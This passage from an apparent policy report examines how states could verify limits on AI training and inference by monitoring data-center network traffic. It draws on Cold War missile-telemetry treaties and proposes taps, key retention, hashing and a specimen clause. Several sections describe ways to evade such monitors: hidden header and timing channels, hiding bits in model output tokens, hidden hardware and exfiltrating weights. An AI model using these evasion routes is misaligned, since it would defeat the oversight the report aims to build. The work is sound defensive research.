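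Some evidence suggests that one rack can be enough for inference. Hedgehog's *Vera Rubin scales up the rack* describes inference tests on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack with no scale-out network attached. Both stages of inference ran inside the rack and communicated over NVLink. A Cisco design guide for smaller servers treats fast network adapters between servers as optional for pure inference but recommends at least 200 Gb/s per GPU for training. Both companies sell networking products, so they have little reason to understate how much bandwidth inference needs.

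### Channels that nobody measures

The A100 prototype monitored only the connections the test used. In a real facility, data might also leave through an undeclared cable or some other physical route. MIRI considers this manageable if the verifier accepts a very small leak instead of trying to prevent all leakage. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. A leak of that size would add less than a thousandth to a cap of 1 megabyte per second.

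The proposed defenses combine shielding, sensors, guards and unannounced inspections. MIRI estimates that the components would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price, but the estimate comes from three weeks of research, and no one has tested the complete system.

Random inspections can limit how much hidden equipment a prover installs. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain it and inspectors open *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

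1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the servers contained hidden equipment, opening 60 servers would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. This assumes that inspectors always recognize the equipment. MIRI is unsure whether they could recognize equipment that a state had built into ordinary-looking components, even if they took the hardware apart completely.

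## Rules on telemetry encryption in arms-control treaties

Byte counters, flow records and packet traces are useful only while the prover leaves its traffic open to measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile tests. A test missile radioed measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The other country intercepted this signal to check that the missile stayed within treaty limits, but it learned little if the tester encrypted it.

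SALT II (1979) banned telemetry encryption only where it impeded verification. START I (1991) banned nearly all of it, and New START (2010) replaced the ban with a small yearly exchange of recordings.

### What telemetry revealed about a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has several stages, each with its own engine, which drop away as they burn out. Many missiles carry more than one warhead, each inside a reentry vehicle that protects it during its return through the atmosphere. A dispensing mechanism, often called a bus, aims and releases the reentry vehicles one at a time.

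SALT II limited features that a satellite could not photograph. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, each side could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if its launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing type's, or if it had a different number of stages. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the bus that releases them and any decoys. The treaty also limited the number of reentry vehicles on each type, and counted each release maneuver as a reentry vehicle even if the bus released nothing.

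Telemetry let the other side weigh the missile in flight:

mass = thrust / acceleration

Suppose a missile's last engine produces 60,000 newtons of thrust and, ignoring gravity, the missile accelerates at 20 meters per second squared just before the engine burns out. The remaining mass is 3,000 kg, so if the empty stage weighs 1,000 kg, the throw-weight is 2,000 kg. If a second missile with the same engine and stage reaches 21 meters per second squared, its throw-weight is about 143 kg, or 7 percent, lower, which is enough to make it a new type. The analyst also needs the thrust, which other telemetry, such as engine pressure, helps to estimate. From the times at which parts separate, the analyst can count the stages and reentry vehicles.

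### SALT II and the meaning of "impedes"

Time reported that the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data its warheads transmitted during tests over the Pacific in July 1978. That October, according to a press report in the CIA Reading Room, Soviet negotiators rejected a written understanding on which test data each side could scramble. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, then called for a total ban on scrambling such data.

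The two governments settled on a general principle instead. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (Vance, 1978) describes the US secretary of state's December 22 talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Vance understood Gromyko to accept a ban on withholding telemetry where this impeded verification. But Gromyko had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could ever impede verification, and had not directly withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it.

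The next day, Vance tried to apply the principle to a specific case. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) records that he told Gromyko the encryption used on July 29 would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him, but that did not amount to agreement.

The Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from another test that same month while Vance was negotiating, this time of the SS-18, its heaviest ICBM, according to the CIA Reading Room's *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. US officials said the test had jeopardized their ability to verify the planned treaty. The CIA Reading Room's *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, the press report that carried their statement, already called the new provision ambiguous.

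The final text left each side free to encrypt telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". It did not list the measurements the other side needed or specify how much difficulty counted as impeding verification. An agreed statement defined deliberate concealment as measures meant to "hinder" or "impede" verification, which supports a broad reading but provides no test. The two sides could take disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that had no power under the treaty to impose a decision.

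The United States also had trouble proving its case without damaging its own intelligence work. Soviet officials asked which information the United States could not pick up. It refused to say, because the answer would have revealed the limits of its listening equipment, according to another press report in the CIA Reading Room. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, a US participant in the talks calls the December 1978 concession on encryption a "Catch 22".

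In January 1984, President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet telemetry encryption violated SALT II (Reagan Library, 1984). The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and announced in 1981 that it would not. The report therefore treated encryption before 1981 as a breach of a legal obligation and later encryption as a breach of a political commitment.

The report used the SS-X-25 missile to illustrate the problem. The Soviet Union had declared another missile as its one permitted new type and argued that the SS-X-25 was not new. US analysts had usable data from only one test. The report called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the missile a "probable violation". A year later, Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* called the missile a violation, without the qualification. It also repeated the finding on encryption and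 said that the Soviet Union had given no satisfactory explanation.

The change from "probable violation" to "violation" can support either side of the argument about encryption, which may have delayed the judgement but did not prevent it. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that encryption made verification harder without impeding it, and noted that the administration still published regular updates on Soviet forces. Outsiders could not settle the question because the evidence about what US listening stations had missed was secret. Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, citing encryption among other violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

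### START I and its telemetry protocol

Under START I, neither side had to show that encryption had impeded anything. Article X, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, required the tester to take measurements during every flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile and to broadcast all of them. It banned any activity that denied full access to the data, and named four:

- encryption
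- jamming
- sending the signal in a narrow beam, which a distant listener would miss
- encapsulation, which means storing the data on board, for example in a capsule that the tester recovers later

Article X also prohibited the tester from using a reentry vehicle to send data about the missile's stages or bus. The reentry vehicle was the only part of the missile whose data the tester could sometimes encrypt, so this rule stopped the tester from hiding other data by sending it from there.

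The tester then had to hand over recordings of the broadcast. The original deadline was 50 days after the test, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the telemetry protocol, and a joint commission later extended it to 65. The later version, the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, required the tester to identify, with the tapes, any periods with missing or poor recordings and to describe how the data was arranged, down to the number of bits in each word.

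The tester also had to supply a profile of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings per second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared. In the earlier example, an error of that size would change the estimated mass by about 15 kg. Article X let the tester decide what to measure, but even a tester who installed fewer instruments had to provide this profile, which contained the figures most relevant to throw-weight.

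The tester did not have to explain everything it broadcast:

| Data | What the other side received | What the tester could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, stage separation and release of reentry vehicles | Readable broadcast, recording, and the names and conversion factors needed to interpret the numbers | Nothing |
| Other measurements of the stages and bus | Readable broadcast, recording and data format | What each number measured and how to convert it to physical units |
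| Measurements from the reentry vehicles | Usually a readable broadcast and recording | Data format and meaning; in some tests, the content |

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate data on at most eleven flight tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. For each missile type that had flown with a bus, the limit was four. Except on the Minuteman II, an old US missile, the tester could encapsulate data only during the part of reentry when hot gas surrounds the vehicle and interferes with radio. If the tester recovered those recordings, it had to share them. It could encrypt data only in tests of retired missile types and in up to two tests a year of one current type, and only data from the front section after it separated from the rest of the missile.

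Both sides could check the tapes against their own recordings of the broadcast, but those recordings had gaps. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Signal Parameters*, a declassified memo from the agency that runs US spy satellites, describes the data obtainable from Soviet broadcasts as "adequate but not robust". It recommends exchanging tapes and having the Soviet Union keep its signals at least as strong as before. Another memo from the agency, *DNRO Input on START Delegation Questions on "One Watt"* (1990), discusses the difficulty of collecting telemetry sent at one watt. Article X sets no minimum power, although the general ban on denying access might have covered a deliberately faint broadcast.

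If a tape was incomplete or its quality was too poor to process, the recipient could send a formal notice. The tester then had 45 days to explain the fault or, if possible, supply a new copy. Each side provided the other with playback equipment. The US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred the recipient from publishing the data without agreement.

The protocol reduced many possible disputes to facts that both sides could check, such as whether a tape was complete or a test fell within the annual quota. The commission could also adjust details without amending the treaty. The State Department's text cites six of the commission's agreements, on matters such as deadlines, equipment and the information that had to accompany encrypted tapes. The detailed rules probably reduced conflict, but they were not the only reason for it declining. The Soviet Union dissolved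 five months after the signing, and relations between Washington and Moscow were much better in the 1990s than in 1984.

### New START's annual exchange

New START kept START I's exchange of telemetry recordings but dropped its general ban on encryption. The United States and Russia exchanged telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five each a year. Each country chose which of its own launches to include, so it could leave out tests of its newest missile.

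The treaty needed telemetry less than its predecessors had. It did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads deployed on missiles, which inspectors could check on site, instead of inferring a number from flight tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the end of the Cold War may also have given each side more confidence that the other intended to comply. The telemetry exchange served mainly as a gesture of openness.

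For launches whose telemetry they shared, the two sides kept many of START I's arrangements. According to the contents of the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the telemetry annex covered summaries of the recordings, data for interpreting them, playback equipment and training in its use.

New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended by up to five (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). The parties extended it in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026. A wider political conflict ended the telemetry exchange, and the exchange's technical rules could not prevent that.

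### How far the comparison holds

No agreement between states on AI appears to contain a comparable rule yet. Under SALT II, everyone could detect the encryption, but the parties argued about whether it impeded verification. A clause that banned encrypting data-center traffic "where it impedes verification" would invite the same argument. To prove that it did, the verifier might have to reveal what its traffic monitor could and could not recognize, which would help a prover design a disguise.

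START I avoided this by specifying what the tester had to do. It also separated the few measurements that the other side needed in full from those that the tester could leave unexplained. In a data center, byte totals and endpoints might be the equivalent of the measurements needed in full, while the content of the traffic stays secret.

Data centers produce far more data than missile tests. Each missile test lasts about half an hour. Even if its telemetry filled a 10 Mb/s channel, it would total about 2.25 GB, which a single 400 Gb/s data-center link can carry in less than a twentieth of a second. A large site has thousands of such links and its traffic never stops, so the two sides could not exchange complete recordings as they did with telemetry tapes.

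START I's deadlines would also be too long for AI training. At peak speed, the 1,024 H100s in the earlier example could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 11 days, before a 65-day deadline.

A verifier would also find it harder to tell whether a prover is hiding something on an encrypted link. A listener could recognize an encrypted telemetry broadcast without reading it, but padding and dummy packets on an encrypted link look the same as real data. The verifier would therefore have trouble enforcing a ban on them without access to the keys or the machines.

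Telemetry described the testing country's own missile, and that country could decide how much to reveal. Data-center traffic includes the conversations and documents of users who are not parties to any treaty. A general ban on encryption would expose this data to anyone who could tap the links.

The US government met a milder version of this problem with rockets that launch satellites. A satellite's telemetry may be secret for reasons unrelated to missiles, but exempting it from the encryption rules could also hide missile development. In a declassified memo, the National Reconnaissance Office recommended exempting the satellite's telemetry at least from the moment the satellite separated from the final rocket stage. That division worked because the separation was physical. In a data center, users' data and training traffic can share the same encrypted link, so a verifier would have no similar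 point at which to divide them.

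## Transparency clauses for encrypted traffic in declared AI data centers

To avoid a dispute like the one under SALT II over what impedes verification, an AI agreement could state exactly what the operator of a declared data center must leave measurable. The table compares five options, which the parties could combine or apply to different links.

| Option | What the verifier gains | What the prover reveals | What can go wrong |
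|---|---|---|---|
| Byte counters only | Volume on each link, and a basis for a cap | How busy each pod is | Compressed or rare exchanges stay below the threshold; data leaves by an uncounted link |
| Readable headers, fixed formats and declared padding | Endpoints, flows and the groups of machines that work together | Size and timing of jobs, and often the size of a model | The prover's software writes false headers; software updates break the format |
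| Integrity protection without encryption on chosen links | The content of those links | Gradients, weights or user data, to anyone with a tap | Spies read the link; software encrypts the data before it reaches the link |
| Session keys retained and released later | The content of selected recordings, inside a verification facility | Ideally, only the facility's verdict | The prover loses the keys, a spy steals them, or the hardware never releases them |
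| Hashes of all traffic, checked on demand | Proof that data produced later is the data that crossed the link | The hashes, their timing and the verdicts | The prover loses data; the verifier guesses short messages from their hashes |

### Counters, headers and unencrypted links

Byte counters require the least from the prover. They detected both kinds of training in the four-GPU test, but they cannot distinguish a 2 TB backup from 2 TB of gradients.

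Readable headers also show the endpoints, which often settle that question. An agreement could specify the protocol, the fields that stay readable and the permitted packet sizes. It could also require a readable field for the amount of padding in each packet. The prover's software would fill in this field, so the verifier would still have to open some packets to check it.

Under the third option, the sender keeps the authentication tag but does not encrypt the data. MACsec and IPsec both allow this. The receiver can still detect tampering, and a verifier with a tap can read everything. But gradients and activations are only long lists of numbers, so Cankaya suggests that the prover label each transfer with its job, data type, layer and training step. The verifier could then recompute a sample and compare the results. The labels would add very little traffic.

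Under this option, a spy with one hidden tap on a storage link could copy a model's weights, so the option suits links inside a guarded room better than links between buildings.

### Opening encrypted traffic afterward

On an ordinary encrypted link, two servers agree on a temporary session key and keep it in memory. The operator controls the servers, so it can save a copy before the software deletes the key. If the operator releases the key after the session, the key decrypts the tap's recording of that session but no later one. Cankaya concludes that encryption alone does not rule out verification.

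Ten million 32-byte keys take up only 320 MB, but recording a full 400 Gb/s link would produce about 4.3 PB a day in each direction. A verifier would therefore have to record short samples at random times.

A prover could also try to cheat by revealing a different key from the one it used. With AES-GCM, a sender who knows two keys can construct a message that passes the tamper check under both but decrypts to different data under each. To prevent this, the prover could give the verifier a hash of each key when the session begins. The hash is a short number computed from the key. A different key would give a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out a random key from its hash.

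According to Cankaya, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover keys that confidential-computing hardware creates and later erases. A prover might still save the keys for PCIe transfers if it runs its own protected virtual machine, but not if the virtual machine belongs to a customer.

Cankaya considers two ways around the problem. One is to leave the tapped links unencrypted and protect the data center and the verification computers with guards and physical barriers. Cankaya argues that customers would not necessarily lose their privacy, because most privacy-focused AI services already rely on measures such as keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. Taps on the outside links would also expose an operator who exported customers' data, but only afterward, whereas confidential computing is meant to prevent such theft.

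The other option is an active tap that decrypts traffic from one end and re-encrypts it for the other. Cankaya expects this to be more complex and to slow traffic somewhat. The hardware at each end would also have to accept the tap as a legitimate partner, which secure hardware is designed to refuse.

Baker and colleagues suggest either releasing keys only to chips that the prover oversees, if the hardware allows it, or not using confidential computing in regular operation. Some on-chip verification methods need confidential computing, so the operator could switch it on for occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware.

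These solutions may conflict with the strictest standards for protecting model weights. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants at a workshop on AI verification found possible obstacles in the encrypted network traffic requirements of Security Level 5, which is meant to protect weights from the most capable states. Cankaya mentions workarounds but does not describe them or the conflict. The two probably conflict because such a standard favors encrypting internal links and making the keys hard to extract, while verification needs either plaintext or keys. An archive of old session keys would also be a valuable target for spies, who could use it to decrypt any recordings of those sessions.

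### Hashes checked on demand

In the fifth option, the prover keeps its own traffic records. A tap computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the prover has to produce data that gives the same hashes, so it cannot rewrite its records.

Cankaya's system overview places these checks in a sealed room inside the prover's data center. The room contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set rebuilds the files from the packets, repeats the declared computation and checks it against the rules. The room releases a verdict only if they all agree. Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

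- If the prover cannot produce the data, or the data gives a different hash, the prover has failed the check.
- If the repeated computation gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, so the parties investigate.
- If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate the disagreement.

A malicious computer could pass one bit to the verifier with each deliberate fault, so the parties would also agree on a maximum fault rate.

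If 1 percent of the hashed groups contain evidence of a violation, checking 300 groups at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, provided that each check detects any evidence present.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. If every token travels in its own 200-byte message, the prover would have to store about 1,260 PB a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. With one hash per message, the verifier would have to store another 200 PB.

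Hashing many messages together saves most of the verifier's storage and protects users' privacy. A language model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so if the rest of each message were predictable, a verifier who received a separate hash for every token could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing 100 packets at a time makes this impractical.

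Traffic between accelerators is too large for the prover to keep, so Cankaya proposes taps that store small random samples. Cankaya estimates that tap equipment would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price for the outside links and between 0.2 and 1.5 percent of that price for the optical links between accelerators.

Hashing does not solve the problem that confidential computing poses. If the hardware has erased the keys, the prover can produce ciphertext that matches the hash but cannot show what the ciphertext contains.

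### Hidden messages in headers and timing

A sender can put information outside the content that a tap hashes. Network protocols let the sender choose some header values, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers. Choosing between two ports conveys one bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. The timing and order of packets can also carry information. A prover could use these channels to get the results of a secret computation past the taps, and the verifier's equipment could leak the prover's secrets through them.

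Replacing freely chosen header values with fixed or random ones (normalization) removes most of the header channel. Holding packets briefly and releasing them on a fixed schedule (retiming) limits the timing channel.

The aim is to make hidden channels too slow to be useful. Cankaya calculates that smuggling out 0.1 percent of the text produced by a 100,000-GPU cluster would require 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s, far more than the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate.

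### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues propose, combines these measures with hashing. It sits at the edge of the data center, between the gateway that removes outside encryption and the internal network. A large site would need many of them. For outgoing traffic, the device works as follows:

1. Before any packets arrive, a machine belonging to the prover and one belonging to the verifier each commit to a random number and then reveal it. The device combines the two numbers, so neither party controls the result. It prepares a long list of such numbers and uses them in order.
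2. A component called an active warden overwrites the free header fields with numbers from the list and sets padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right connection.
3. The warden holds the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of each group of packets, without the headers. The packets continue to their destination.
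5. The hashes pass through a second retiming stage, which the prover controls, so the verifier's processor cannot send messages through their timing.
6. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check them. With another splitter, the verifier's processor can confirm that the prover's retiming stage did not alter them.

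Incoming packets go through similar steps in reverse. Each party can watch the other's components through the splitters, so the design does not need a chip that both trust. If the operator also encrypts traffic end to end inside the building, the device hashes the ciphertext and the prover stores the session keys. A prover who chose those keys freely could hide messages in them, so the parties might generate the keys from shared random numbers as well.

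Retiming alone does not stop the prover, who controls all of the connections, from choosing the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per interval.

The largest remaining channel is the text of the model's answers. Small rounding differences can change a token when the verifier repeats a computation, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. If the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly, this channel would close. The design also does not restrict hidden messages in incoming requests, because users can write whatever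 they like.

The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 Mb/s, while a typical outside link carries 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built active wardens that run at 100 Gb/s, but their designs assume one trusted party controls the warden.

### Taps inside the cluster

The gateway records none of the traffic between accelerators. Baker and colleagues examine taps for that traffic in an appendix to their report. Tapping an individual chip would mean handling terabytes per second on connections that are proprietary or built into the chip's package. A server's network connections carry about 100 GB per second and have more open designs, but taps there would miss traffic that stays inside the server. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a 1 TB drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data or process it immediately.

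In the procedure Baker and colleagues sketch, the taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the kernels. The verifier re-runs some of these kernels on computers that both parties have secured, to confirm that the chip's instructions do what the prover claims. The verifier then has to establish that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

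Baker and colleagues call this last step an unsolved problem. The verifier could predict from the declared program what the taps should have recorded, which may require a compiler that both parties trust, or try to reconstruct the program from the recordings. Until one of these methods works, the verifier can use samples from inside the cluster to expose a false declaration, but not to confirm that a declaration is complete. The parties would also have to design taps that both trust, build the secured computers and block other routes for the data.

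As an additional check, Baker and colleagues suggest that a tap might fill most of a cluster's memory with known data and then retrieve it. If the data came back intact, this would show that little memory was left for an undeclared model.

### What metadata costs the prover

A prover has good reasons to resist even limited disclosure. The volume of gradient traffic suggests the size of a model, and addresses on external links may identify customers. A competitor who knew when a large training run started and finished could predict a release.

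Traffic volume can also reveal revenue. Cankaya gives the example of a group of servers that produces 50 billion tokens a day, worth $100,000 at $2 per million tokens. At 250 bytes per token, that comes to 12.5 TB of outgoing traffic. Anyone who knew the format and the price could estimate the operator's sales from a byte counter.

Giving the verifier one total for many pods would hide some of this, but a violation might then be lost in ordinary variation. If 100 pods each send 22 MB per second to users, a 3 percent rise in demand adds 66 MB per second, more than the 50 MB per second that one group sends in the earlier DiLoCo example. Totaling traffic over longer intervals hides violations less than combining more pods does, because even infrequent exchanges add up over a day or a week.

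Delaying the figures protects research schedules and product launches, but 10,000 H100s at peak speed could pass the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. The verifier would therefore need to receive alarms immediately, though routine totals could wait a week.

The prover may also fear that the monitoring equipment sends out more than the parties agreed. Giving the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives addresses this, and the verifier gives up little because the prover can already measure its own traffic. The verifier should still keep its choice of samples secret until it has recorded them.

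### A specimen clause

This clause is written for an agreement that limits large training runs. It combines counters, fixed formats and retained keys. An agreement that restricts which models a prover may run would probably need hashes of all traffic as well. The time limits are illustrative.

1. **Links covered.** The Operator shall list every data link that leaves a pod or the facility, and shall disconnect any such link that is not on the list.
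2. **Permitted protocols.** On listed links, the Operator shall use only the protocols, header formats and padding that the Annex permits. It shall keep all session keys for 90 days and give the Inspectorate a hash of each key when the session begins.
3. **Counters.** The Inspectorate shall count the bytes that cross each listed link in each direction. It shall receive hourly totals for each pod after seven days, and an immediate alarm if a total exceeds the limit in the Annex. The Operator shall receive a copy of all these data at the same time.
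4. **Samples.** The Inspectorate may record short samples of traffic at random times and shall store them at the facility under joint seal. On request, the Operator shall release the matching keys to the joint verification room within three days. Only the verdict shall leave the room.
5. **Notice of changes.** The Operator shall give 14 days' notice of any change that may alter the volume, format or encryption of traffic. It may install an urgent security fix at once and give notice within one day. After any change, the parties shall review the limits in the Annex. If new equipment would end a measurement, the Operator shall not use it until the parties have agreed on a replacement.
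6. **Disputes.** The Operator shall explain any alarm, missing record or missing key within two days. If the Inspectorate rejects the explanation, it may examine samples and inspect the pod. A commission with a neutral chair shall rule within ten days, and the Operator shall keep the pod's traffic below half its limit until then. The Inspectorate need not show that the missing information impeded verification.

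### Testing the clause

Suppose a software update makes an operator's serving program send ten tokens per message instead of one. In OpenAI's format, labels make up almost all of each message, so a group of servers that used to send 96 MB per second now sends only about 10. The drop sets off no alarm, but if the limit is 100 MB per second, the operator now has 90 MB per second to spare, more than enough for the DiLoCo run at 50 MB per second. Paragraph 5 covers this case only if the inspectorate reviews updates that reduce traffic as carefully as those that increase it. An operator could also abuse the exception for urgent fixes, so the Annex should limit how many such fixes an operator may install each year without notice.

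Suppose the operator replaces eight-GPU H100 servers, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, with Vera Rubin racks in confidential mode, which encrypts it. If each server was a pod and each rack becomes one, NVLink traffic still stays inside the pod, and the counters at its boundary work as before. But the pod has grown from 8 to 72 GPUs, so more training fits inside it and the parties have to recalculate the limit.

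If the inspectorate had also been reading the NVLink traffic under a separate arrangement, paragraph 5 would keep the racks idle until the parties agreed on a replacement, such as turning confidential mode off. The operator would also break paragraph 2 if the new hardware encrypted a listed link and never released the keys. An operator with billions of dollars' worth of idle equipment would press for a weak compromise. Fourteen days' notice is therefore too short for new hardware, and the parties should settle these issues before the operator orders it.

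One night, a pod limited to 50 MB per second raises its outgoing traffic from 20 to 100 MB per second for six hours. This sets off the alarm, and the operator says it was making a backup. The extra 1.7 TB could be a backup, but it is also enough to carry six hours of traffic from the DiLoCo run.

The inspectorate can first check whether the data went mostly one way, as it would in a backup. It then asks for the keys to that night's samples. If the samples contain the declared files, the inspectorate can accept the explanation. If the keys are missing, the operator has broken paragraph 2, whatever caused the surge.

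The hardest outcome would be samples that decrypt properly but contain numbers nobody can match to declared work. Such samples might come from a violation, a software fault or an incomplete declaration. Cankaya treats the rules for investigating them as partly a political question and leaves them open. Under the clause, the commission would have ten days to decide, and the operator would have to keep the pod's traffic below 25 MB per second while it did so.
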